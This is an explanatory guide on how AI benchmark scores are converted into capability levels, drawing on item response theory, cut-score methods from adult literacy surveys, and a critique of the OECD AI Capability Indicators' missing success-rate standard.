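# How AI benchmark results are turned into capability levels, and what "robust and reliable at a level" means

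## What it means to say that AI is at a level

An AI capability level is one step on a scale that runs from easy tasks to hard ones. Public bodies, research institutes and AI companies use such scales to summarise how much AI can do. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), for example, has a five-level scale for language. Its *Overview of current AI capabilities* puts the best AI systems of November 2024 at level 3 on that scale.

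Saying that AI is at a level is a fairly strong claim. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* defines the level to report as the highest one at which AI shows "robust and reliable performance". Nobody can measure that directly, so people infer a level from test results, expert judgement and comparisons with human performance. They also have to decide what counts as success, and whose success counts. Two groups of evaluators can therefore assign different levels based on the same test results without either making a mistake.

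### Why people want levels

Most of the test results come from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, with a scoring rule, that people use to compare AI systems. Each task or question in it is an item. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls a set of tasks an "evaluation" and notes that others say "benchmark". This guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators in nine countries and the European Union.

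A benchmark result is usually a percentage, the share of items that the system got right. Outsiders can do little with it. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which scored 0.893 on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and says that no one really knows whether this means AI is ready for use throughout the economy.

An AI system's score of 70% on a test is hard to interpret without a comparison. Blind guessing would yield about 25% if every question offered four possible answers, but almost nothing if the questions were open-ended. The score is impressive if specialists in the field get 65%, but poor if schoolchildren get 95%. The International Network therefore recommends a baseline, such as the score of a group of people, to show whether a result is strong or weak. Percentages also go out of date quickly. Once the leading systems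 all score near the maximum, the benchmark can't be used to tell them apart, and evaluators call it saturated.

A scale of levels is meant to be easier to read than benchmark scores. Each level has a level descriptor, a written account of what a system at that level can do. Someone who has never heard of MMLU-Pro can read a descriptor and compare it with the demands of a job. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026) does this systematically by mapping the OECD's levels to occupations. Regulators can also use levels, since the European Union's AI Act requires regular monitoring of what AI can do.

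A level descriptor is easy to read, but it claims much more than the test results behind it show. Saying that a system is at level 3 covers a whole class of tasks, most of which nobody has tried on it, while saying that it answered 70% of the items correctly covers only those items. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes that evaluators fill in a card for each evaluation, starting with what a higher score should mean. It could mean, for example, better average performance on a set of items or mastery of a defined set of skills, and the paper warns that results of these different kinds are not directly comparable. A benchmark percentage is normally an average, but a level descriptor reads like a claim of mastery.

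### Models, systems and the state of the art

It also matters whether a level describes a model or a system. A model is a trained network that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. People usually use a model as part of a system, which also includes a harness, settings and safeguards. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The settings include the reasoning effort, which is how much work the model does on a problem before it answers. Safeguards are technical measures with which the developer tries to stop users from getting harmful information or making the system take harmful actions.

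All of these can change a test result. According to the International Network, more reasoning effort generally improves performance and costs more. Two companies that host the same model may serve it with materially different capabilities. The same model in two harnesses should therefore be treated as two systems, which may deserve different ratings.

Safeguards also make it harder to say what a system "can" do. A system may refuse a chemistry question that its model could answer, and a test scored only on correct answers will count the refusal as a failure. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". On that account, a refusal is not evidence that the system lacks the capability, and an evaluator who wants to measure the capability has to look for prompts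 and settings that bring it out, which is called elicitation. Elicitation is useful for investigating how a model might be misused. A company that wants to buy the system with its safeguards on would find it more useful to have a record of how the system behaves with them on, including its refusals.

The state of the art is the best performance any system has shown by a given date. It may combine results from different systems.

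### Two systems with the same score

An invented example shows how loosely a score determines a level. Two systems, A and B, take a benchmark of 500 items, with 100 at each of five levels of difficulty.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 98% | 95% | 80% | 50% | 27% | 70% |
| System B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Each system gets 350 items right, so a league table would show them as equals. To assign levels, the evaluator also needs a required success rate: the chance of success on tasks of a level that counts as being at that level. (Testing specialists call it the response probability.)

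If the required success rate is 50%, System A is at level 4, where it succeeds on exactly half the tasks, and System B is at level 5, the top of the scale. If the required rate is 80%, A drops to level 3 and B has no level, because it falls short even on the easiest tasks. At 95%, A is at level 2 and B still has no level. The order of the two systems has reversed, though neither system has changed. B's position is especially sensitive to the required rate, since raising it from 70% to 71% moves B from level 5 to no level.

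Levels have an advantage over averages, which depend on the mix of items. If the benchmark had 300 items from level 1 and 50 from each of the others, A would score 84%. With 300 items from level 5 instead, A would score 48.5%. B would score 70% in both cases. Once someone has fixed the required rate, A's level would be the same under every mix.

System B is a deliberately unusual example. A test-taker who completes 70% of the hardest tasks should normally complete more than 70% of the easiest. If many real systems had results like B's, the most likely explanation would be that the scale ranks tasks in an order of difficulty that does not hold for AI. A scale of levels only works if success rates fall, at least roughly, as the levels rise.

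To understand a claim that AI is at level 3, a reader needs to know how often a system must succeed, under what variations, and whether the claim is about one system or the best of many.

### How often must the system succeed?

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) follows an international standard in defining reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". Read literally, "without failure" means a 100% success rate, so neither A nor B would be reliable at any level. In practice, somebody has to choose a lower threshold, and the right one depends on what the system is for. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks, notes that 90% accuracy may be enough for a system that works alongside a person but too little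 for one that works alone.

A success rate can mean two different things. System B succeeds on 70% of the 100 items at level 3. It may always solve the same 70 items and never the other 30, or it may have a 70% chance of solving each item every time it tries. A single run of the benchmark is not enough to distinguish these cases, but five runs are. In the first case, System B solves 70 items all five times. In the second, it solves only about 17 items all five times, because 0.7⁵ is roughly 0.17.

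A system is reliable when it succeeds repeatedly on the same kind of task under the same conditions. The chancy version of B is not reliable on any single item, and the Princeton University comment makes the same point about an agent that succeeds 70% of the time on a task. The fixed version is easier to work with because its users can find out which tasks it fails and give those to somebody else. Its success rate across level 3 is still no higher than 70%, so a claim that it is "reliable at level 3" would have to exclude the 30 items it never solves.

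### Under what variations?

A system is reliable if it succeeds consistently when a task is repeated under the same conditions, and robust if it still succeeds when inessential features of the task change, such as the wording, the setting or the tools.

Suppose the evaluators reword every item of the invented benchmark without changing what it asks for, and System A's results fall to 96, 90, 62, 31 and 12%. With a required rate of 80%, A was at level 3 on the original wording but is at level 2 on the new one. The level 3 result therefore depends on the wording of the test as well as on the system.

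A system can be reliable without being robust, or robust without being reliable. If it solves an item on every run but fails when the item is rephrased, it is reliable on that item but not robust. NIST's draft guidance, as quoted in the Princeton University comment, defines robustness as the ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". A system that fails three times in ten whatever the circumstances meets that definition, so a claim of robust success has to include a success rate as well as a list of the changes in circumstances it covers. Terminology also varies. The Princeton researchers use "reliability" as a wider term that includes robustness, consistency, predictability and safety; their "consistency" is close to reliability in the narrow sense of repeated success.

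The word "inessential" in the definition is hard to apply. Most people would agree that using a synonym or a different file name is an inessential change to a task. Changing the language might also be inessential for an international bank, but matter a great deal for a village school. Sometimes the level's descriptor sets the limits. For example, level 2 of the OECD's scale for handling objects requires a robot to cope with low to moderate clutter, so failure on a very cluttered table does not count against a robot at that level. Where the descriptor gives no limits, someone has to decide which changes leave a task at the same level and which make it harder.

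### One system, or the best of many?

Suppose now that level 4 covers two sorts of task in equal numbers, drafting contracts and reading engineering drawings, and requires a success rate of 80% on each sort. System C succeeds on 90% of the contracts and 40% of the drawings. System D's rates are the reverse, so each system succeeds on 65% of the tasks overall. The best result on record for each sort is 90%, so the state of the art is at level 4, even though no single system is.

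Someone could write a program that sends contracts to C and drawings to D, but the combination would be a new system and would need its own test. The OECD cautions that abilities shown in narrow applications may not combine easily into one system with general performance. It also states that its scales reflect the general state of the art, and that any specific system may lack some aspects of a capability the OECD has rated.

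Ratings of the state of the art and ratings of one system serve different readers. A ministry planning for the next decade has good reason to ask what any system has been able to do, because other developers may soon match what one has achieved. A hospital about to buy System C needs to know how that system performs with the harness, settings and safeguards the hospital will use.

### Which evidence bears on the answers

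Running the same items repeatedly shows how often a system succeeds, provided that evaluators keep the result of every item on every run and publish more than the average. Altering the items, for example by rewording them, rearranging files or making a tool fail halfway through, shows which variations the system can handle. A table of the best score on each benchmark is evidence of the state of the art, but a claim about one system requires running that system on all the tests in a single, recorded configuration. These practices are not yet settled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 call for comments, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge".

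None of these tests establishes which level a task belongs to. Evaluators can ask experts to judge this by comparing the tasks and test results with the descriptors. Evaluators also fall back on expert judgment where tests are missing. The OECD reports that language and vision have decades of benchmarks, while social interaction and creativity lack formal assessments.

Statisticians can instead estimate difficulty from which systems succeed on which benchmarks, and place systems and benchmarks on one numerical scale. The numbers on this scale still need to be interpreted. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which builds such a scale, acknowledges that it is unclear exactly what a "capabilities score" of 3 means.

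Comparing AI systems with people gives more familiar units, such as the share of people a system outperforms or the time a skilled person would take to do the same task. But someone still has to choose which people to compare with, and the OECD acknowledges that its own scales differ, with some using the average person and others using experts.

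## From test scores to levels: the theory from human testing

Schools, licensing boards and governments turned test scores into levels long before anyone tested AI. Their main statistical tool is item response theory, a family of models that place test-takers and test items on one numerical scale. For each item, the model gives a curve showing how the chance of success rises with the test-taker's ability. Jo and Wilson, who proposed the evaluation card described earlier, note that a growing number of AI evaluators also use item response theory, often so they can use fewer test questions.

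### The Rasch model

The simplest version, the Rasch model, has one number for each test-taker and one for each item:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

P(success) is the probability that a particular test-taker gets a particular item right. Ability is a number assigned to the test-taker and difficulty is a number assigned to the item, both in units called logits. exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

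When ability equals difficulty, the formula gives 1 / (1 + exp(0)) = 1/2, so an item's difficulty is the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of success. The chance is 73% for a test-taker one logit above the item's difficulty and 27% for one who is one logit below it.

An evaluator who requires more than an even chance needs to know how far ability must exceed difficulty. Call this margin m and solve for it:

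1. P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))
2. 1/P = 1 + exp(−m)
3. (1 − P)/P = exp(−m)
4. m = ln(P / (1 − P))

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which undoes exp, and P / (1 − P) is the odds of success.

| Required success rate | Odds of success | Margin of ability over difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 67% | about 2 to 1 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 2.94 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

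A system with an ability of 3 can handle tasks up to difficulty 3 if the required success rate is 50%. At 80% the limit drops to 1.61, at 95% to 0.06 and at 99% to −1.60. Raising the required rate from 95% to 99% lowers the limit more than raising it from 50% to 80%. No finite margin between ability and difficulty gives a 100% success rate, so no system on this scale can perform "without failure", as the definition of reliability quoted by NIST requires.

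The scale also has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty. To interpret an ability of 3, readers need a description of the tasks with difficulties near 3.

In a survey of people, the probabilities come from many people who each try an item once. A rate of 80% means that about 80 in 100 people of that ability get the item right, but it is not evidence that any one of them would succeed on four attempts out of five. With AI, repeated runs can directly measure how often a single system succeeds on an item.

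### Items that separate test-takers sharply or weakly

The Rasch model gives all items curves of the same shape, but the chance of success rises more steeply with ability on some real items than on others. PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-old students, therefore gives each item a second number, its discrimination, which measures this steepness.

In the usual formula, discrimination multiplies the difference between ability and difficulty, so the higher an item's discrimination, the smaller the difference required for a given success rate. For an 80% success rate, ability must exceed difficulty by 0.69 on an item with a discrimination of 2, and by 2.77 on an item with a discrimination of 0.5.

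Which of two tasks is harder can therefore depend on the required success rate. One example comes from the 1992 National Adult Literacy Survey, in which the US Department of Education tested about 26,000 adults on everyday reading and arithmetic and reported the results on scales from 0 to 500. Kolstad's *Literacy Levels and the 80 Percent Response Probability Convention*, a chapter of the survey's technical manual, lists the scores that adults needed for various chances of success on the survey's tasks. For a 50% chance, they needed 278 points to state the argument of a long newspaper story in writing and 281 to find two behaviours in a long article that met a condition, so the second task was slightly harder. For an 80% chance, they needed 329 and 317, so the first task was harder.

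In the Rasch model, systems that answer the same items and get the same number right receive the same ability estimate. Jo and Wilson point out that when items differ in discrimination, the estimates depend on which items each system missed, so two systems with the same number of right answers can receive different estimates.

### What counts as being "at" a level

Once items and test-takers share a scale, dividing it into levels requires choosing a success rate. The OECD defines the difficulty of a PISA item by a 50% chance of success, but uses about 62% when it sorts items into levels. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills uses 67%, and the 1992 US survey used 80%. In the Rasch model, success rates of 62%, 67% and 80% mean that the test-taker's ability exceeds the item's difficulty by 0.49, 0.71 and 1.39 logits, respectively.

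A level also covers a range of difficulties. PISA's levels are about 0.8 logits wide, so a student at the bottom of a level has about a 62% chance of answering its easiest items correctly and about a 42% chance on its hardest. PISA counts this student as being at the level, even though they would fail most of its hardest items.

Kolstad recalculated the 1992 survey's results under other success rates, so the survey is a good test of how much the choice of rate matters. The survey had five levels for prose literacy, which is skill in reading continuous text such as a newspaper article. Its designers rated each task for features that make reading hard, such as the amount of distracting information. They listed the tasks by the score at which an adult had an 80% chance of success and looked for points in the list where the ratings shifted upwards. They placed the level boundaries at 225, 275,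 325 and 375.

To change the rate without changing what the levels meant, Kolstad first used 71 prose tasks to estimate how their features predicted difficulty at each of 15 success rates. He then made up sets of typical tasks for the five levels, predicted their average difficulty at each rate, and put the new boundaries halfway between the averages. The levels therefore stood for roughly the same kinds of task throughout. These are the percentages of US adults he found at each level of prose literacy:

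| Required success rate | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 27 | 32 | 18 | 3 |
| 70% | 15 | 21 | 31 | 24 | 9 |
| 65% | 13 | 19 | 30 | 26 | 12 |
| 50% | 9 | 13 | 24 | 30 | 24 |

Changing the rate moves adults between levels without any change in how well they read. At 67%, which falls between two rows of the table, 13 to 15% of adults would be in the lowest level instead of 20%, and 32 to 36% would be in the two lowest levels combined instead of 47%. The country has 191 million adults, so each percentage point is almost two million people.

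Moving from 80% to 65% lowered the first boundary by 23 points, nearly half the width of a level, while the standard error of the national average was only 0.7 points. A survey can measure a population very precisely and still report a headline figure that depends on a convention most readers have never heard of.

### Choosing the rate

The designers of the 1992 survey wanted 80% because they thought that an adult with a 50% chance of doing a task correctly had not mastered it. Kolstad found this argument too coarse, because mastery requires a success rate well above 50% but not 80% in particular. The same argument would support 70, 75 or 85%, and each would have produced different results.

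He also noted that the reverse holds: anyone reporting what adults cannot do should require a very low chance of success. If that chance is set at 20%, only 5% of adults fall below the boundary of Level 1. The other 15% of adults in the original Level 1 would neither reliably succeed nor reliably fail at its tasks, so it would be wrong to call them unable to read at that level.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI. In the previous section's invented example, System A was at level 3 under an 80% requirement, but it completed half of the level 4 tasks. The rating would badly mislead a planner who wants to know which tasks AI cannot do. The same is true for anyone worried about misuse, since a system that succeeds half the time can do a lot of harm.

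One statistical reason to prefer 50% is that it balances the two kinds of error, saying that people can do a task when they can't and saying that they can't when they can. Another is that the curves are most precise there. The National Research Council's *Measuring Literacy* (2005), an expert committee's review of the survey, illustrates this with a task in which adults wrote a short letter about an error on a credit card bill. The score for a 50% chance of success was between 245 and 248, and the score for an 80% chance was between 278 and 283. The uncertainty becomes very large at 90, 95 or 99%, because the curve flattens as it approaches 100%.

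This is a problem for AI because a company that wants to leave a system unsupervised may well need a 99% success rate. A curve fitted to ordinary test results predicts performance poorly at that rate, so the company would do better to run the system many times on relevant tasks.

The letter-writing task also shows why assigning a task to a single level can be misleading. Under an 80% requirement it sits at 280, in Level 3, but under requirements of 67% and 50% it sits at 264 and 246, both in Level 2. In the committee's illustrative calculation, 55% of the people in Level 2 would get it right. The committee recommended that reports show the chance of success at every level, so that readers don't assume people in Level 2 can't do a task placed in Level 3.

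### How panels set cut scores

Levels are separated by cut scores, the lowest scores at which a test-taker is counted as having reached each level. The designers of the 1992 survey chose their cut scores by looking for breaks in a list of tasks, and the committee was not convinced that other people would have seen the same breaks. Usually, a panel of people who know the subject and the test-takers sets the cut scores by following a fixed procedure.

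In the modified Angoff method, panellists imagine a test-taker who only just belongs at the level. Each panellist estimates the probability that this person would get each item right, then adds up the probabilities to get the person's expected score. If the probabilities on a five-item test are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the expected score is 3.2. The cut score is the average of all the panellists' expected scores.

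Specialists disagree about whether people can do this well. Some think the method yields defensible results, while others think that estimating probabilities for an imaginary person, item by item, is too hard a task. The bookmark method is meant to be easier:

1. The organisers choose a required success rate, usually 67%, and print the items in a booklet from easiest to hardest, using real test results.
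2. Each panellist reads the level descriptor and works through the booklet, asking whether a person with the skills it describes would have a 67% chance on each item.
3. The panellist puts a bookmark at the first item where the answer is no.
4. Panellists at the same table compare their bookmarks, discuss them and decide again.
5. The organisers convert the bookmarks into scores on the scale, take the median, and show the panel what share of test-takers would land in each level.
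6. Panellists make a final decision, and the median of their scores becomes the cut score.

The National Research Council committee used this method in 2004 to set new levels for the adult literacy surveys. It also ran an experiment on the required success rate. It split 42 panellists among nine tables and assigned rates of 80%, 67% and 50% to three tables each, with matching booklets.

The choice of rate affected the cut scores because the panellists moved their bookmarks too little. A borderline person has a 50% chance on harder items than they would answer correctly 80% of the time, so a panel using 50% should have placed its bookmarks further into the booklet. With perfect use of the rates, this would have cancelled out the lower score that the 50% rate assigns to each item. For the "basic" level of prose literacy, the median bookmark was on the sixth item at both 80% and 67%, and on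 the eighth at 50%. The resulting cut scores were 226 at 80%, 211 at 67% and 205.5 at 50%.

Most of the panellists understood which way to move their bookmarks under a different rate, but not how far. In a follow-up questionnaire, 27 out of 37 gave the correct direction. Panels of AI experts would probably not do much better without practice.

The committee kept the bookmark method and settled on 67%. Panellists had disliked working with 50%, and the committee thought 80% was too strict for how people used the survey. It accepted that health specialists might want 80% for reading medical instructions, where mistakes can have serious consequences. Its final cut scores for prose were 210 for basic, 265 for intermediate and 340 for advanced, and it warned that another panel would probably have produced somewhat different scores.

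Other methods start from the test-takers. In the contrasting-groups method, for example, panellists sort people into those who have clearly met the standard and those who have not, and the cut score is set where it best separates the two groups. But the committee found that every method depends on judgement. A careful procedure makes the judgement fairer and easier to repeat, though it can't make a cut score correct.

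### Linking a test to a scale

A cut score applies to the test for which the panel set it. AI evaluators usually have a harder problem, because they want to use results from many benchmarks to place a system on a scale that none of those benchmarks uses. Connecting a test to such a scale is called linking. Robert Mislevy and Robert Linn, two American testing specialists, set out the main types of linking in the early 1990s. Each type supports a weaker conclusion than the one before it.

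Equating, the strictest way to link scores from two tests, requires that both be built to the same specification and measure the same ability with the same precision. The standard case is two sittings of the same exam. After equating, it makes no difference which test somebody took.

Calibration still requires that both tests measure the same ability, but one may be harder, longer or more precise. Shared items can put them on a common scale. For example, shared tasks linked the 1992 literacy survey to the 1985 survey of young adults, and other shared tasks linked it to its 2003 successor.

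Projection predicts the result of one test from the result of another, and the two may measure different abilities. It requires a group that has taken both tests, and its accuracy for other people depends on how closely they resemble that group. For example, reading scores may predict mathematics scores quite differently among engineers than among schoolchildren.

Moderation matches results from tests that measure different things and lack adequate data to connect them. Statistical moderation matches results by their position within a group, so the top tenth on one test counts the same as the top tenth on another. In moderation by judgement, experts decide which results deserve the same level. Either way, the results count as equal for some purpose, even though the tests don't measure the same ability.

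The literacy committee itself ran into the limits of linking. It hoped to set one cut score for prose, documents and arithmetic together, and it found that results on the three scales were very highly correlated. But the survey's statisticians had estimated difficulty separately on each scale, so nobody could tell whether a given prose task was harder than a given document task, and the committee had to give up the idea. When it compared its levels with the levels US adult education programmes use to track students, it found only a "rough parallel".

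Most AI levels are set through moderation by judgement, in which experts read the level descriptors, look at the benchmark results and decide which level fits. A typical scale consists of descriptors and has no test of its own, so it shares no items with any benchmark, which rules out the usual form of calibration. Projection would need a group of systems with known levels as well as benchmark scores, but the levels are what the evaluators are trying to find out.

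Such judgements can be sensible, but it is easy to give them too much weight because they are based on numbers. Adding items to a benchmark would make the percentage score more precise, but it would not make it any more certain which level the score corresponds to. To find out how certain that is, the organisers would have to give the same evidence to a second panel.

### Whether the test measures the ability it names

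Even a perfect link is no use if the test measures the wrong thing. Validity is whether a test result supports the conclusion people draw from it. One part of validity, construct validity, is whether the test measures the ability it is named for, such as reasoning. Jo and Wilson give the example of MMLU-Pro, where a single question may draw on factual memory, command of language and several kinds of reasoning, so we can't tell from a higher score which of these has improved.

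One way to check what a test measures is to ask what makes its items hard. Kolstad reports that four task features accounted for 87% of the variation in difficulty among the prose tasks in the 1992 literacy survey. The most important was the kind of match a reader had to make between the question and the text, which ranged from finding a stated fact to combining several pieces of information. This is decent evidence that the survey measured skill in using written information. If word length had explained most of the difficulty, the survey would have looked more like a vocabulary test.

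A test can measure the right ability and still not support the claims people make from its scores. The designers of the literacy survey said they had not studied how much literacy adults need to hold a job or run a household. When the results came out, commentators still described the two lowest levels as too low for a well-paid job. The National Research Council concluded that no cut score on the survey could separate adults who read well enough to function in society from those who do not, and that nobody could fix this afterwards. The same caution applies when people compare an AI level with the demands of an occupation, because even an accurate language rating does not test whether the system can do the work.

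AI benchmarks have a poor record on validity. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences with a team of 29 experts. They found recurring weaknesses in how benchmark designers defined what they were measuring, chose tasks and scored answers. Only about 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models. Because these conferences are selective, the sample probably doesn't make benchmarks as a whole look worse than they are.

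Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues also found that benchmarks often require abilities that have little to do with the one they are supposed to measure (*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*). A mathematics benchmark with wordy questions, for example, may partly test reading. An expert who uses it to place systems on a mathematics scale will then underrate one that calculates well but reads badly.

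### Assumptions that may fail for machines

Human testing draws on a fairly stable population. The 1992 survey used a representative sample of US adults, and a task would have been about as hard for that population a year later. There is no comparable population of AI systems. Developers release new models every few weeks, many closely related to earlier ones, and the choice of models for a study often depends on which ones the researchers can access.

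This matters most for methods that infer abilities from the pattern of results across many systems. Zhou and colleagues describe two such analyses of language models, one that found three underlying abilities and one that found a single general ability. Their own method rates the demands of each task in advance, so it does not depend on which other models are in the study.

The Rasch model also assumes that items have the same order of difficulty for everyone. If item 1 is easier than item 2, the formula gives every test-taker a better chance on item 1. Human results depart from this to some extent, as the two newspaper tasks showed. AI systems may depart from it much further, because they sometimes fail on tasks that people find easy. System B in the earlier example, which scored 70% at every level, is an extreme case. The formula would still produce an ability for B, but would wrongly predict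 that it does better on easy tasks than on hard ones.

Statistical models of human testing also assume that a test-taker's unexpected errors are random and cancel out over enough items. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems' errors are often systematic and depend on the phrasing of the question, the system's settings and the rest of the conversation. They propose adding a separate term to the statistical model for each of these influences. The effect of phrasing could cancel out if a benchmark contained many natural wordings of each question, but most benchmarks contain only one. Adding more questions in the same style would then give a more precise estimate of how well the system handles that style, but might not make the estimate of its ability any more accurate.

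## Expert ratings on described scales: the OECD indicators

The OECD AI Capability Indicators are nine scales on which experts have rated AI. Each scale covers one human ability, such as language or vision, and has five levels. Level 1 describes problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 describes a system that could reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The OECD released the indicators as a beta version on 3 June 2025 and asked AI researchers and policy makers for comments.

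A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists worked with the OECD on the scales, in a process that took five years. Another 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. Some of the reviewers considered whether the nine scales covered enough ground, while others checked individual scales in their own fields. The ratings are for the best AI systems of November 2024, and the OECD explains each of them briefly:

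| Ability | Level | Main reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models have wide knowledge and work in many languages, but reason poorly and state false information |
| Social interaction | 2 | Language models have strong social memory but limited social perception |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules, excels in narrow fields such as logistics planning |
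| Creativity | 3 | The game-playing program AlphaZero produced efficient and surprising strategies |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models monitor their own understanding but struggle to evaluate what they know |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models generalise from stored knowledge but don't learn step by step from the world |
| Vision | 3 | Systems cope with modest changes in lighting and appearance, but not with large ones |
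| Manipulation (handling objects) | 2 | Robotic arms work in highly controlled factories |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Robots do pre-defined tasks well in structured places, but can't reliably do multi-step tasks |

All nine ratings are at level 2 or 3, which mostly reflects how the OECD drew the scales rather than AI's abilities. The lower levels describe steps that AI had already taken and the upper levels describe steps still to come, so the state of the art was bound to fall near the middle. The OECD calls the pattern an indirect consequence of its approach. AI is therefore not necessarily as close to people in vision as it is in language, even though both are at level 3.

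We would learn more from a change of level. If a later panel using the same descriptors raised vision from 3 to 4, that would be evidence that AI systems had improved.

### Why the OECD rates abilities

Economists who study automation often break jobs into tasks and ask which ones a machine could do. The OECD thinks this works badly for tracking AI, because a modern economy has thousands or tens of thousands of distinct tasks. Most tasks also require several skills, and AI may be good at some and bad at others. The OECD indicators instead cover nine abilities, which are much easier for a minister or a journalist to follow.

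The OECD also wanted its scales to outlast benchmarks, which saturate, sometimes within months. Human abilities change little from one decade to the next, so a scale that covers the full range of human performance should remain useful until AI surpasses that range. The OECD suggests that reaching level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a test for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the full range of human cognitive and social abilities.

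This choice leaves the OECD short of tests. Ideally, every scale would have a formal test that both people and AI systems could take, but for many abilities nobody has built one. The OECD values tests designed for people mainly as a source of ideas for new AI tests. It therefore uses whatever evidence it can find and asks experts to fill the gaps.

### From evidence to a level

The procedure has four steps:

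1. Experts write five level descriptors for an ability, ordered by how difficult the tasks are for AI.
2. They collect evidence, which may include benchmark results, competitions and studies of individual systems.
3. They judge how relevant each piece of evidence is and compare it with the descriptors.
4. They choose the highest level at which AI shows robust and reliable performance.

This is moderation by judgement, the loosest of the types of linking in the previous section.

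The vision rating illustrates step 4. The experts found a few systems with some level 4 capabilities, but the OECD says that none of these systems was reliable enough for a level 4 rating.

There is less evidence for the higher levels of a scale. The lowest levels cover solved problems, on which AI is often faster and more accurate than people. The middle levels often have standard benchmarks. The upper levels describe abilities that have only new tests or none, and for these the OECD relies on experts' estimates.

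A rating of 3 could mean that AI failed at level 4, or that nobody had a good way to test it at level 4. The OECD's explanation of the vision rating suggests actual failures, since systems could not cope with large changes in lighting. Creativity has no formal assessments, so the top of its scale depends much more on the experts' judgment.

### All aspects or most aspects?

The OECD describes the rule for assigning a level differently in two chapters of the same report. In the chapter on method, it says that AI at a given level can simulate "all aspects of the capability" up to that level, but in the overview of the ratings it requires only "most aspects" of what the level describes.

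The language rating depends on which version applies. In its short form, the level 3 descriptor covers five things:

- understanding and producing meaning reliably, using broad knowledge
- advanced logical and social reasoning
- processing text, speech and images
- supporting a diverse range of languages
- adapting through repeated rounds of learning

The experts thought language models were on the threshold between levels 2 and 3. They saw three weaknesses: poor analytical reasoning, a tendency to hallucinate (present false information as true) and an inability to learn dynamically. They chose level 3 because the models had most of the other aspects of that level. If the rule had required all aspects, they would have had to choose level 2 on the same evidence.

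The two versions may be compatible if AI as a whole must cover all aspects of a level, while any one system needs to cover only most of them. The OECD's statement that its scales reflect the general state of the art supports this reading. But then some other system would have to supply the analytical reasoning that language models lacked, and the OECD doesn't name one in its explanation of the language rating.

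Under the "most aspects" rule, it also doesn't matter which aspects are missing. Someone reading only the level 3 descriptor would expect AI to show "advanced logical and social reasoning", although weak reasoning was one of the experts' main objections. The creativity rating has a similar problem. Its level 3 descriptor includes generalising skills to new tasks and integrating ideas across domains, and it is hard to see how AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, does the latter. The OECD justifies AlphaZero's rating on the grounds that its solutions were useful and surprising, which is a narrower achievement.

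The OECD could easily fix this by publishing each descriptor as a checklist, with the experts' verdict on every aspect. A reader who cared about reasoning would then see a "no" beside it, whatever the overall level.

### Hallucination on four scales

Hallucination is a useful test of consistency because it affects several abilities, and the experts dealt with it differently on each.

Hallucination counted against language models on the language scale but did not stop them from reaching level 3. On the knowledge scale, the descriptors don't require AI to overcome hallucination until level 5, so models could hallucinate and still be at level 3. On the metacognition scale, critical evaluation of knowledge comes at level 3, and language models stayed at level 2 partly because they struggled with it.

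Hallucination decided the rating on the problem-solving scale. Language models met some of the level 3 requirements, such as solving problems described in ordinary language, but the OECD's experts found them too brittle for that level. They thought the same of the preview version of OpenAI's o1, one of the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The experts therefore kept the rating at level 2, which symbolic AI had already reached.

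The OECD attributes these differences to varying opinions about how hard hallucination will be to fix, and says that future versions may need to harmonise them. The experts who worked on different scales seem to have made different forecasts, and the ratings partly depend on those forecasts. A reasonable defence of the differences, which the OECD doesn't rely on, is that the same flaw can matter more for one ability than for another. A fluent paragraph with one false date still shows skill in language, but one false step invalidates a proof.

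The problem-solving scale also raises doubts about the order of the levels. An article by the OECD's team puts language models at level 1, below symbolic AI at level 2. Yet according to the overview, language models could already do some of what level 3 requires. In this they resemble System B in the invented example, whose success rate did not fall as the tasks became harder. This suggests that the scale's order of difficulty fits symbolic AI better than it fits language models.

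### The missing success rate

The OECD uses three similar phrases for the standard that AI has to meet, and gives no success rate for any of them. The method chapter requires "robust and reliable performance". The overview says that systems must have the relevant aspects "consistently and reliably", and the executive summary says that each level describes what AI can do "accurately and consistently".

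It is surprising that the OECD set no success rate for the AI ratings, because it does set one for PISA and the Survey of Adult Skills. Kolstad could work out how much the choice of rate mattered in the 1992 literacy survey, but nobody can do the same for the AI ratings. When the experts said that vision systems were not reliable enough for level 4, they might have been thinking of one failure in five or one in a thousand.

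The upper levels have few tests, and their descriptors have no fixed set of tasks on which to count failures. The experts could still have agreed on an acceptable failure rate to keep in mind, even if people are not very good at applying one. Without it, two experts may disagree about a level only because one of them would accept more failures.

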